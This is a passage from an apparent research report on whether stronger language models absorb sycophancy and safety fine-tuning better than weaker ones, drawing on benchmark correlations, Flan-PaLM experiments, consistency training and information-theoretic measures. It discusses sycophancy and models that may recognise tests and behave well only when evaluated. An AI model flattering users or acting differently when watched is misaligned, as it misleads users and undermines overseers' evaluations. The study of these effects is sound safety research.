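| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | Being both truthful and informative | 0.50 | 0.73 |
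| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in a conversation | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| HaluEval, all parts | Recognising made-up content | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HaluEval, question answering | Recognising made-up answers | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.66 | −0.67 |

The clearest sign of absorption would be a benchmark whose scores are uncorrelated with capability among base models but strongly correlated with it among chat models. None of these benchmarks shows that pattern. The first three correlations are higher among chat models but were already substantial among base models, and both HaluEval correlations are lower among chat models. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, came closest to being uncorrelated among base models. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.03 among base models and only 0.20 among chat models.

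The sample is also too small for the differences to mean much. With 27 models, a rough 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.4 to 0.85, which includes 0.81.

The sycophancy result is the most relevant to the developer's problem, and it does not support the idea of a gap. Stronger models were more sycophantic, and this was just as true of chat models as of base models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, also worked somewhat better on stronger chat models. The correlations between capability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak ranged from −0.28 to −0.43.

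That does not rule out absorption, since the developers of these models may have done little about sycophancy at the time. Ren and colleagues anticipated that a new training technique could make a safety benchmark start to correlate with capability, and they recommend measuring the correlations again as techniques change. They would welcome a robustness technique with that effect, because researchers could then work on problems that larger models will not solve.

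### Models from the same developer

Comparing models from the same developer should remove some of the differences in training between companies. Wang and colleagues did this in their July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, for six organisations with at least four models each. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, and safety with one test of how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios and another of its resistance to jailbreak prompts.

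Within organisations, some correlations between capability and safety were positive and others negative, averaging −0.14 for the fictional scenarios and 0.26 for the jailbreaks. If each of the six correlations came from four unrelated models, their average would have a standard error of about 0.24, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. A strong tendency for better models to absorb more safety training should have produced larger averages, at least if each company trained all its models in the same way, but a weak tendency could easily have gone unnoticed.

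The developer made a much clearer difference. After adjusting for capability, it accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety ranks on the fictional scenarios and more than half on the jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge scores can therefore differ considerably in safety depending on who made them.

Correlations across all the organisations were no more stable. Among the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 on the fictional scenarios and 0.08 on the jailbreaks. After the set grew to about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 and 0.34. Wang and colleagues say that none of this is causal.

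### What a safety benchmark is measuring

Another difficulty is that a safety benchmark may partly measure ability. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that were too easy or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

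BBQ, a popular test of social bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A stronger model could therefore get a better bias score without learning anything from safety training.

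Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same concept. A developer who tests a fix with only one question format could mistake skill at that format for absorption, so testing with at least two is worthwhile.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks ranked models in nearly opposite orders, because the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Harmless items are included to detect this problem.

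All 53 models were already instruction-tuned, so these results cannot show what the tuning changed. Testing a model before and after a fix is better for this, because any reasoning ability it already had is present both times.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Even if a safety benchmark ranked released models in order of capability, that ranking could have several causes unrelated to how much each model learned from the same examples.

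The simplest alternative explanation is unequal training. A company may put more safety work into its flagship model than into its small ones, because more people use the flagship or because it could do more damage. The flagship would then be safer because it received more safety training. The large differences between developers in the audit by Wang and colleagues suggest that such decisions can easily outweigh differences in capability.

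Safety examples may also appear in pre-training data. Recent web text includes refusals by chat assistants and discussions of sycophancy, and a developer can deliberately add more. If a newer, stronger model has seen a lot of this text and an older, weaker one has seen little, the fix teaches the weaker model something the stronger one has already seen. The models on a ladder have all seen the same text. If the larger ones remember more of it, that supports the latent knowledge explanation and is no longer an alternative to absorption. Pythia is useful here because its training text dates from 2020, before chat assistants were widely used.

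Small models often learn from text that larger models wrote, a process known as distillation. This could hide a real gap between small and large models, because a small model can learn safe behaviour from a large one rather than from a fix. It could also exaggerate the gap if the small model copies the wording of refusals but not the judgement behind them, since it would then do badly on unfamiliar items. Larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's pre-training data, and Howe and colleagues suspect that this is one reason robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. The narrower range of sizes is another.

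Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test could behave well on it and badly elsewhere, so it would appear to have absorbed the fix. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their questions may be in the training data. New questions that resemble ordinary use reduce this risk but can't rule it out.

A weak model can also appear safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the audit by Wang and colleagues, asks a model to carry out harmful tasks and scores how much of each task it completes, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.89 for safety and the 70-billion-parameter version 0.78, which may reflect a difference in competence more than in willingness. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family the order was reversed, with the full model at 0.60, mini at 0.51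 and nano at 0.42. If incompetence hides some of a weak model's safety failures before a fix, the measurement of how much of the fix it absorbed will also be wrong.

A developer can avoid unequal safety training and differences in pre-training data by starting from base models on one ladder and giving them all the same fix. Choosing a ladder whose small models did not learn from larger ones also removes distillation. A model may still pass because it recognized the test or was not capable enough to fail it, so the developer still has to read replies and check whether a model that passed could have failed.

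### A safety patch at different sizes

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) changed models of different sizes directly, without training them. They compared a chat model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and used the difference to calculate a small change to its weights. They then applied this change to public fine-tuned versions of the same model, many of which had become less safe.

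Their results include two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen. The table shows averages across the fine-tuned versions. Absorption is calculated from the failure rates and gains they report. The last column shows the change in how often the models accepted harmless requests.

| Model | Failures before | Gain in points | Absorption | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.1% | 8.5 | 0.17 | −2.1 points |
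| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 1.3 | 0.04 | −4.4 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3% | 3.5 | 0.10 | −1.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.3% | 5.6 | 0.12 | −7.6 points |

The smaller model improved more in the Llama family, while the larger one improved more in Qwen. Most of the difference in Qwen disappears when the gains are converted to absorption, the share of initial failures removed, because the larger model had more failures to remove. In both families, the larger model also lost more of its willingness to answer harmless requests.

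This is weak evidence for or against an effect of size. The two Llamas and the two Qwens come from different generations, each size had its own collection of fine-tuned versions, and Han and Takahashi applied the patch at twice the strength to the larger models. Their three automatic judges all agreed on only 22.4% of replies, and relying on a single judge could turn some of the average gains into losses. Most importantly, the patch involves no learning from examples, so it can show how strongly a model responds to a push in a safer direction, but not how much it would absorb from 300 dialogues.

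### How well established the gap is

Confidence in the gap should depend on which version of the claim is at issue.

It is fairly well established that larger classifiers need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. The result held for two model families, and general findings on data efficiency support it. But the classifiers also differed in their starting points and in the difficulty of their training examples, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from better learning.

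There is moderate evidence, all from one set of experiments, that larger models generalize what they have learned further to unfamiliar cases. The effect depends on the task and on how unfamiliar the cases are.

So far, little evidence supports the claim that larger models improve faster after accounting for their starting point. The proportional gains in adversarial training count against it, as does the advantage of small models after training on a weak attack.

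It is plausible, but not yet well established, that stronger chat models absorb a narrow fix more completely than weaker ones. The sycophancy fix that Wei and colleagues tried on Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models, is closer to the developer's situation than any of the work on classifiers. Correlations among released models add very little evidence, because too many other causes could produce or hide them.

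A developer who sees a gap between two commercial models should therefore try to reproduce it on a ladder, using items that all the models fail at about the same rate before fine-tuning. If the gap disappears, it probably came from how the original models were trained or tested, and none of the four explanations is needed.

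## Testing whether the fix draws on what the model already knows

According to the latent knowledge explanation, stronger models do better because they know more. Knowing more facts could help them both learn and apply the rule "do not let the user's opinion override the facts".

Suppose a user in one of the developer's 300 dialogues insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant politely disagrees. A model that knows the capital is Canberra can connect the disagreement with the user's error, but to a model that doesn't know this, the assistant could look as if it were contradicting users at random.

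### The Flan-PaLM experiment

The synthetic-data fix that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 is still one of the most direct tests of this idea, though their models are long out of date. Their 17 datasets contain about 1.7 million labelled examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. They could turn a review labelled positive into the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, or the false claim that it is not. A fixed template then added the invented professor, with a random name, age and university.

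They picked 100,000 of these prompts and, for each model, removed those with claims that the model got wrong, so each model trained on a different selection. They mixed the remaining prompts with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained for 1,000 steps. The models were Flan-PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-cont-PaLM, a second 62-billion-parameter version with extra pre-training.

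The main test used 2,500 absurdly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them, and the 8B model did better than chance. When a professor of mathematics endorsed the sum, all four models tended to agree with it. After the fix, the three larger models rejected almost every endorsed sum. The synthetic data contained no mathematics, and the models' average scores on two general benchmarks moved by no more than 1.6 points. The fix therefore probably got them to use arithmetic they already knew, rather than teaching it to them.

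The 8B model went the other way and agreed with all the false sums. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to tell which training claims were true. Without the professor's opinion, it judged the 100,000 claims little better than a coin toss would, and in that case the filter can't do its job. If a model has accuracy a on true-or-false claims, and guesses whenever it doesn't know, then it knows a share 2a − 1 of them. Among the claims that pass the filter, the share it knows is

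(2a − 1) / a

At 80% accuracy, 75% of the remaining claims are useful. At 52% accuracy, only 8% are useful, and the rest are lucky guesses.

The best evidence comes from comparing training with and without the filter. When the filter removed every claim the model had answered wrongly, the 62B model was close to perfect on the endorsed sums, but without the filter it behaved erratically. Only the training data differed, so model size can't explain the change. Flan-cont-PaLM also did best with the filter, while the 8B model did badly with or without it. Wei and colleagues left the 540B model out of this comparison to save computing resources, so whether it needed the filter is unknown.

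The researchers never tested correct sums, on which the model should agree with the professor, so a model that rejected every sum would also have scored 100%. They had tried to include correct sums, but the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them even when no one gave an opinion. It is much easier to see that 49 + 48 isn't two million than that it is 97. The comparison across sizes is also weak because the 540B model had a third of the learning rate of the others, and because the 8B model is worse in every respect, so its failure may not come from a lack of knowledge.

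### A result that does not fit

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. On these questions, a sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the views in the user's short biography. The table shows each model's MMLU score before the fix and how much less often it picked the matching answer afterward.

| Model | MMLU score | Fall in answers matching the user |
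|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 49.5% | 8.8 points |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 59.8% | 4.7 points |
| Flan-cont-PaLM 62B | 65.3% | 10.0 points |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 73.1% | between 4.7 and 8.8 points |

The 8B model could hardly judge the claims it trained on, yet it improved almost twice as much as the 62B model. The larger models also started out more sycophantic on these questions, so they had more room to improve.

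These questions don't require any facts, so a model that knows more has no advantage in applying the rule. But if the latent knowledge explanation were right, the 8B model should still have had trouble learning the rule.

The model may not have learned to ignore the user's view. A model that answers at random matches the user about as often as chance, which looks like an improvement if it used to match more often. Wei and colleagues predicted random answers from a model trained on claims it can't judge, and a model that accepts 1 + 1 = 956446 is clearly not responding much to content. A simple check would be to ask the model each question twice, with users who hold opposite views. A model that ignores the user will give the same answer both times, while one that guesses will often give different answers.

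### Later sycophancy fixes

Small models can absorb this kind of fix. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, synthetic data cut SmolLM's sycophancy from 0.24 to 0.01 on 100 true-or-false test items, an absorption of 0.96. The test presented every item with and without added context, and in one of these conditions SmolLM was already 97% accurate before the fix. The model evidently already contained the relevant knowledge, so its success is what the latent knowledge explanation would predict. However, the training items had the same format as the test items, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fix extends to neighbouring styles.

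Filtering out unknown claims is still part of the recipe. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) includes the filter in the synthetic-data baseline it compares its own method against.

A different type of fix, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), doesn't require knowing which answers are true. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first recorded a model's answer to a question with no opinion attached. They then added a user's opinion favouring a wrong answer and trained the model to reply as it had before. If the model's original answer was wrong, training keeps it wrong, but the example still fits the rule "answer as you would have if the user had said nothing", which even a model with very little knowledge can learn.

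They compared BCT with three alternatives. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activity on the two prompts similar, without training on replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards the original answer over the one the model gives under the user's influence. The last method was ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The training questions came from three other benchmarks, and the test was MMLU with a user suggesting a wrong answer. These absorption figures follow from their results:

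| Model | Failures before | BCT | ACT | DPO | GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 0.23 | 0.05 | −0.93 | −0.33 |

With BCT, the larger Gemma model absorbed slightly more in both generations, but this advantage depends on how absorption is measured. The smaller Gemma 2 model gained more in percentage points (12.8 against 9.6), and the two tied in log-odds at 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by far the most capable of the five models by MMLU score, absorbed the least. With DPO, the smaller Gemma 2 model absorbed nine times as much as the larger one, and Gemini's failures almost doubled. The effect of size in these experiments therefore varies with the training method,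 and the DPO results on Gemma 2 alone would have suggested that weaker models absorb more.

Part of the BCT gap may come from what the models know. A model that gets an MMLU question wrong will sometimes choose the user's wrong answer by coincidence. Each question has three wrong options, so if the user suggests one at random, this should happen on a third of the questions the model would get wrong anyway. For Gemma 2 2B, which was wrong on 39% of the plain questions, that is 13% of the test. A result from Irpan and colleagues supports this estimate. When they copied the internal activity from the plain prompt into the model while it read the prompt with the user's opinion, the model still chose the user's answer 14% of the time.

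No sycophancy fix can be expected to remove these coincidences. When they are subtracted from the failures, absorption under BCT is about 0.45 for both Gemma 3 models, so the gap between them disappears. The gap between the Gemma 2 models remains, with absorption at 0.34 for the small model and 0.44 for the large one. The correction is crude, but it shows that differences in what models already know can look like differences in how much they learn from fine-tuning.

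Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, training each model on 830 to 1,330 prompts that it refused in plain form but answered when a jailbreak was added. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, absorption was 0.96 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.95 for Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 3, it was 0.62 at 4B and 0.86 at 27B. Every model could already recognise and refuse the plain versions of its training requests, so missing knowledge does not obviously explain the gap between the two Gemma 3 models.

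Consistency training relies on good behaviour that the model already shows, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't teach new good behaviour. It can also spread a model's bad behaviour, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that it can worsen existing misalignment.

Training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered Gemini's accuracy on plain MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while Gemma 3 4B lost less than a point. A single fix written for several models may therefore harm a strong model more than a weak one if the target answers are worse than the strong model's own.

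### Telling elicitation from teaching

If the fix only has to bring out something strong models already have, but has to supply something weak models lack, the two should learn differently. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the difference with excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalisable information a model takes from its training data.

The calculation uses prequential coding, which scores the model on each example just before training on it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half and almost 0 when p is close to 1. The sum of these losses over the n training examples is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, and who trains that copy in the same way as each answer arrives.

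Some of that cost would remain however well the model learned, because no model predicts perfectly. EDL therefore subtracts what the trained model would still pay on n new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the model's average loss on held-out examples after all training is finished. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

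Take two invented models, P and Q, that learn from the same four yes-or-no examples and start with no idea of the answers:

| Model | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₃ | ℓ₄ | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Q | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

P's test loss fell by 0.8 bits per example and Q's by 0.4, so P improved twice as much while taking in slightly less information. This is typical of elicitation, where EDL is small relative to the improvement, rather than teaching, where it is large.

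EDL on its own can mislead, because it is close to zero both for a model that learns nothing and for one that already behaves perfectly. Shuffling the labels is a good way to check the set-up, since random answers contain nothing to generalise and should also produce an EDL near zero.

A more informative sign is how EDL per example changes with the dose. In elicitation, it falls from the start, because the first few examples do most of the work. In teaching, it may rise before it falls. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of K separate concepts, where the model must see each concept once to learn it. If learning a concept saves Δ bits whenever it comes up, then approximately

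EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

For 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, this is 0.18 bits per example after 50 examples, 0.30 after about 180, and 0.10 after 1,000. Early on, many of the examples and much of the final test involve concepts the model hasn't seen. Once it has seen nearly all of them, more examples add little.

A developer could plot this curve for each model on a ladder. If it falls steadily for the large models but first rises for the small ones, the fix is probably eliciting what the large models already know and teaching the small ones something new. The training procedure must be the same for every model, because the learning rate alone can change EDL. Any model quickly learns the polite phrases and layout of a dialogue, and Donoway and colleagues show that counting those tokens can hide the pattern. They recommend scoring only the answer, which for a sycophancy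 fix would be the part of the reply that agrees or disagrees.

### Choosing among candidate rules

A fix might need very little information if the model only has to identify which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. If a model has m equally likely rules for how to respond, identifying the right one takes log₂ m bits, which is 3 bits for 8 rules and 10 bits for 1,024.

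A yes-or-no answer supplies at most 1 bit on average, so it takes at least 3 well-chosen examples to identify one rule out of 8, and at least 10 to identify one out of 1,024. The best example splits the remaining rules evenly between yes and no. If only one of 8 rules gives a yes, the example could identify that rule immediately, but the answer will be no seven times in eight, and the example supplies only about 0.54 bits on average. A single example can reliably identify the rule only if it has as many possible answers as there are rules. A full written reply can come closer to this than a yes or no because it may show how the assistant weighed the evidence.

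None of this explains why a stronger model should need fewer examples. It may well have more candidate rules to eliminate than a weaker one. A better starting guess could help it. If the model already assigns a rule a 50% probability, identifying that rule takes only 1 bit, even if there are 1,023 others. Explaining the gap this way would require showing that stronger models assign the right rule a higher probability before fine-tuning.

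These example counts are also very small compared with the 300 dialogues used for fine-tuning. If 10 good examples are enough for the weaker model, both models should learn the rule long before the last dialogue. A gap that remains after all 300 suggests that the right rule was not among the weaker model's candidates, or that every dialogue fits several rules and can't distinguish between them. In the second case, the gap would depend on how broad a rule each model picks.

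### Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning

Experiments on ordinary abilities support the distinction between elicitation and teaching. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) measured EDL across several model families and sizes and found that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance.

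Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before fine-tuning it on a task that needs the skill. The fine-tuning then required about 10 to 100 times less information. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers themselves changed what the model knew.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, limited how much of the model could change instead of how much data it saw. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. For comparison, even a rank-8 adapter for one large matrix can have more than 65,000. It is hard to see how 100 numbers could store a new ability, so the ability was probably there already. But the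 pattern held across model sizes, so the result doesn't by itself give stronger models an advantage. (The length of the shortest program that adapts a model is a related measure, which bears more on how small the change is.)

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the official codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. If the right answer came up at least once, they counted the code as latent knowledge, even if the model's most likely answer was wrong.

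After 20 passes through the data, the model had learned 98.4% of the codes for which it had latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code with latent knowledge and 11.4 without. After Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how common the terms and codes were in the medical literature, latent knowledge was still the strongest predictor and raised the rate of learning by a factor of about 2.6. The model learned codes even faster if they came up in at least 10% of the samples. So knowledge is a matter of degree, and partial knowledge can make a model much easier to train.

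In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes, molecular functions and cell parts, and tested it on others. The model's answers went from wrong to right for only 22 of 379 unseen codes (5.8%), mostly ones for which it had latent knowledge.

This is good evidence that latent knowledge speeds up learning, but it comes from one model, so it can't show that stronger models benefit more. The task is also different, because a sycophancy fix teaches the model what to do when a user gets facts wrong rather than teaching it the facts.

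No one has shown that EDL explains safety fixes. *Bits That Count* covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, but not fixes for a failure style. It is reasonable to expect a safety fix that draws on existing knowledge to show the same signs. To test this, someone would need to measure EDL for the same fix across a model ladder and check whether it predicts absorption.

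### The knowledge-matched test

A more direct test is to compare models only on items whose facts they all know. If the strong models' advantage comes from knowing more, it should disappear on these items.

The developer first removes the user's opinion from each item and asks every model the underlying question. One correct answer isn't enough, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time. Suppose a weak model knows 20% of the facts and guesses the rest. It will pass 60% of the items on a single try, but know only a third of those. If it has to pass five independent checks on each item, it will pass 22.5% of the items and know about 89% of those. Real checks are never fully independent, so the developer should vary the wording and also ask about the opposite of each claim to catch a model that agrees with everything.

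Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's method of looking for one correct answer in 50 works for codes because a model is unlikely to guess one. It would be useless for a multiple-choice question, since a model with no knowledge would almost certainly pick the right option at least once.

The developer should also filter the training dialogues, keeping only those whose facts every model knows. Otherwise a weak model could know every fact in the test and still fail because it didn't know enough of the facts in training to learn the rule. All the models should then train on this shared set. Wei and colleagues filtered the data separately for each model, so their models differed in training data as well as in size.

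The knowledge check has to be repeated after the fix, because a model that has lost a fact during training can't be expected to keep giving the right answer when a user disputes it. In the Gene Ontology experiment, the model had 43 codes right before training and got 24 of them wrong at some point during it. Latent knowledge gave no measurable protection against this.

Suppose absorption on neighbouring-style items was 0.10 for a small model and 0.70 for a large one, as in the original example. If the figures on matched items are 0.68 and 0.72, the gap has nearly disappeared, and latent knowledge is enough to explain the original difference. If they are 0.20 and 0.75, the gap is almost as large as before, and something other than latent knowledge must explain most of it. A result in between, such as 0.45 and 0.72, would mean that latent knowledge explains part of the gap and at least one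 other factor explains the rest.

The gap might close only because items that even the weakest model knows tend to be easy, and every model now passes nearly all of them. The developer should check that the models still failed these items often before the fix, and that absorption afterwards is not close to 1 for all of them. A gap that remains could still come from differences in knowledge. A large model may be almost certain of a fact that a small model only just gets right, and a confident user could sway the small one more easily. Matching the models on how much probability they give the correct answer, and not only on whether they get it right, reduces this problem.

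The false sums are close to a knowledge-matched test for the three larger Flan-PaLM models, because all three recognised the sums as false when no user endorsed them. After the fix, all three were nearly perfect, with no obvious advantage for the largest. The latent knowledge explanation predicts this result, but scores so close to the maximum could hide a difference, and each model had its own training set.

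The developer could also teach the small model the missing facts before applying the fix, much as Donoway and colleagues did with multiplication. This would show what happens when the small model knows more, which matching can't do. A second copy of the small model should get the same amount of training on unrelated facts, in case extra training helps by itself. If only the copy that learned the relevant facts then absorbs the fix as the large model does, the small model's lack of knowledge was limiting how well it absorbed the fix.

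## Testing whether the fix is a small change that pre-training made easy

Under the superficial alignment explanation, a weak model could have learned every fact in the developer's test and still absorb less of the fix, because it needs a bigger change before it uses those facts to contradict a confident user. This explanation combines a well-known hypothesis about all language models with an assumption about how strong and weak models differ. The evidence is much better for the hypothesis than for the assumption.

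### The hypothesis and its early evidence

Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that alignment mainly selects a format that a model already knows. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align the model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and most of the rest written by the researchers. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's replies at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. The raters also tended to prefer it to the same base model trained on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples.

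Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful or offensive requests. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the malicious intent was implicit. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

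Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained adapters for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models substantially less harmful and hardly changed their scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B treated more than half of a set of harmless prompts as dangerous.

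One of their results fits the hypothesis especially well. Even without safety examples, the model usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would still write in support of that claim when told to. It could already make the right judgement, and the training mainly had to make it apply that judgement when following instructions.

Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on safety questions, such as how to break into a house, and tested them on malicious instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. These models complied more often than models whose safety training used instructions. The change made by fine-tuning may have been small, but it did not fully carry over to requests that differed only in phrasing.

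### The missing premise

The hypothesis does not involve model strength, so it can't by itself explain a gap between stronger and weaker models. Bianchi and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they say they do not know whether a larger model needs a different number of safety examples.

The explanation relies on an unstated premise that stronger pre-training leaves a smaller change for fine-tuning to make. It also requires an amount of fine-tuning that is enough for the strong model but too little for the weak one. If the amount is ample for both, the weak model catches up, and the two models absorb the fine-tuning equally well even though the weak one needed a larger change.

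Zhou and colleagues offer one hint that the premise is true. They could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, but found training more stable with at least 2,000. This is weak evidence because it comes from a footnote about one smaller model.

### Measuring the size of the change

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the idea of a small change a precise meaning. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The conditional task complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the model:

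C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, is at least δ }

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks, a short program that uses a pre-trained model can replace the very long one needed from scratch.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on the complexity. There are three practical ways to write such a program. It can contain a compressed prompt, with instructions or a few worked examples, and leave the weights unchanged. It can contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them when it runs. Or it can contain the trained parameters of an adapter or of the whole fine-tuned model. In the experiments, prompts made the best very short programs, training examples the best medium-length ones, and stored parameters the best long ones.

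The developer's fix is a program of this sort. Suppose each of the 300 dialogues has 100 tokens and the model can compress them to 1 bit per token. The fix then takes 30,000 bits, plus a few thousand for the training script. If the shortest program that gets the small model to 90% on neighbouring-style items is 200,000 bits long, training on these dialogues alone can't get it there, whatever the settings. If the large model needs only 10,000 bits, the dialogues could contain enough information, although ordinary fine-tuning may not make good use of it.

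Bit counts are hard to compare between models because each model compresses the training examples itself, and the compressed length is the sum of losses used to calculate EDL. A stronger model usually predicts text better, so it needs fewer bits for the same examples. If it needs 0.8 bits per token and a weaker model needs 1.2, the same 300 dialogues take 24,000 bits for the stronger model and 36,000 for the weaker one. The stronger model would seem to need a smaller change even if both needed exactly the same dialogues, so the number of examples is worth reporting as well as the number of bits.

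### Whether the change shrinks as models get stronger

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated complexity for three pre-trained models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. One task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, on which the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation.

A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score to 72.2%. That size overstates how much information about maths the program had to add, because it includes at least 2,000 bits of Python script. The model could evidently do most of the arithmetic already.

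The smaller models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores on the same problems:

| Model | Approximate best score | Program length at which the score levels off |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo3 7B | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo3 32B | 78.4% | 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) |

As the missing premise predicts, the largest model beats the smallest model's best score with a program short enough to fit in a few text messages.

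However, the figure for SmolLM3 is misleadingly large. It matches the size of 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which means the program stores a fine-tuned copy of the whole model. That copy was trained on a dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program could instead store the dataset and repeat the training, so the true difference between SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 may be closer to a factor of 6 than to 10,000.

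SmolLM3 comes from a different developer and had different pre-training data, so only the two Olmo3 models allow a reasonably fair comparison of model sizes. A more fundamental problem is that the method gives only an upper limit on the size of a change, so it can show that a change is small but never that it is large. Even if the shortest program found for a weak model is long, a shorter one may exist. The premise needs evidence that the weak model requires a larger change, which an upper limit can't provide.

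The results on following instructions are also less encouraging. Models had to obey simple rules, such as writing only in lowercase, which is arguably closer to a safety fix than arithmetic is. All three models' scores levelled off at program lengths only slightly above 10⁷ bits, so this length did not clearly shrink with model size, although the scores reached were different, at 49.6% for SmolLM3 and 68.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3.

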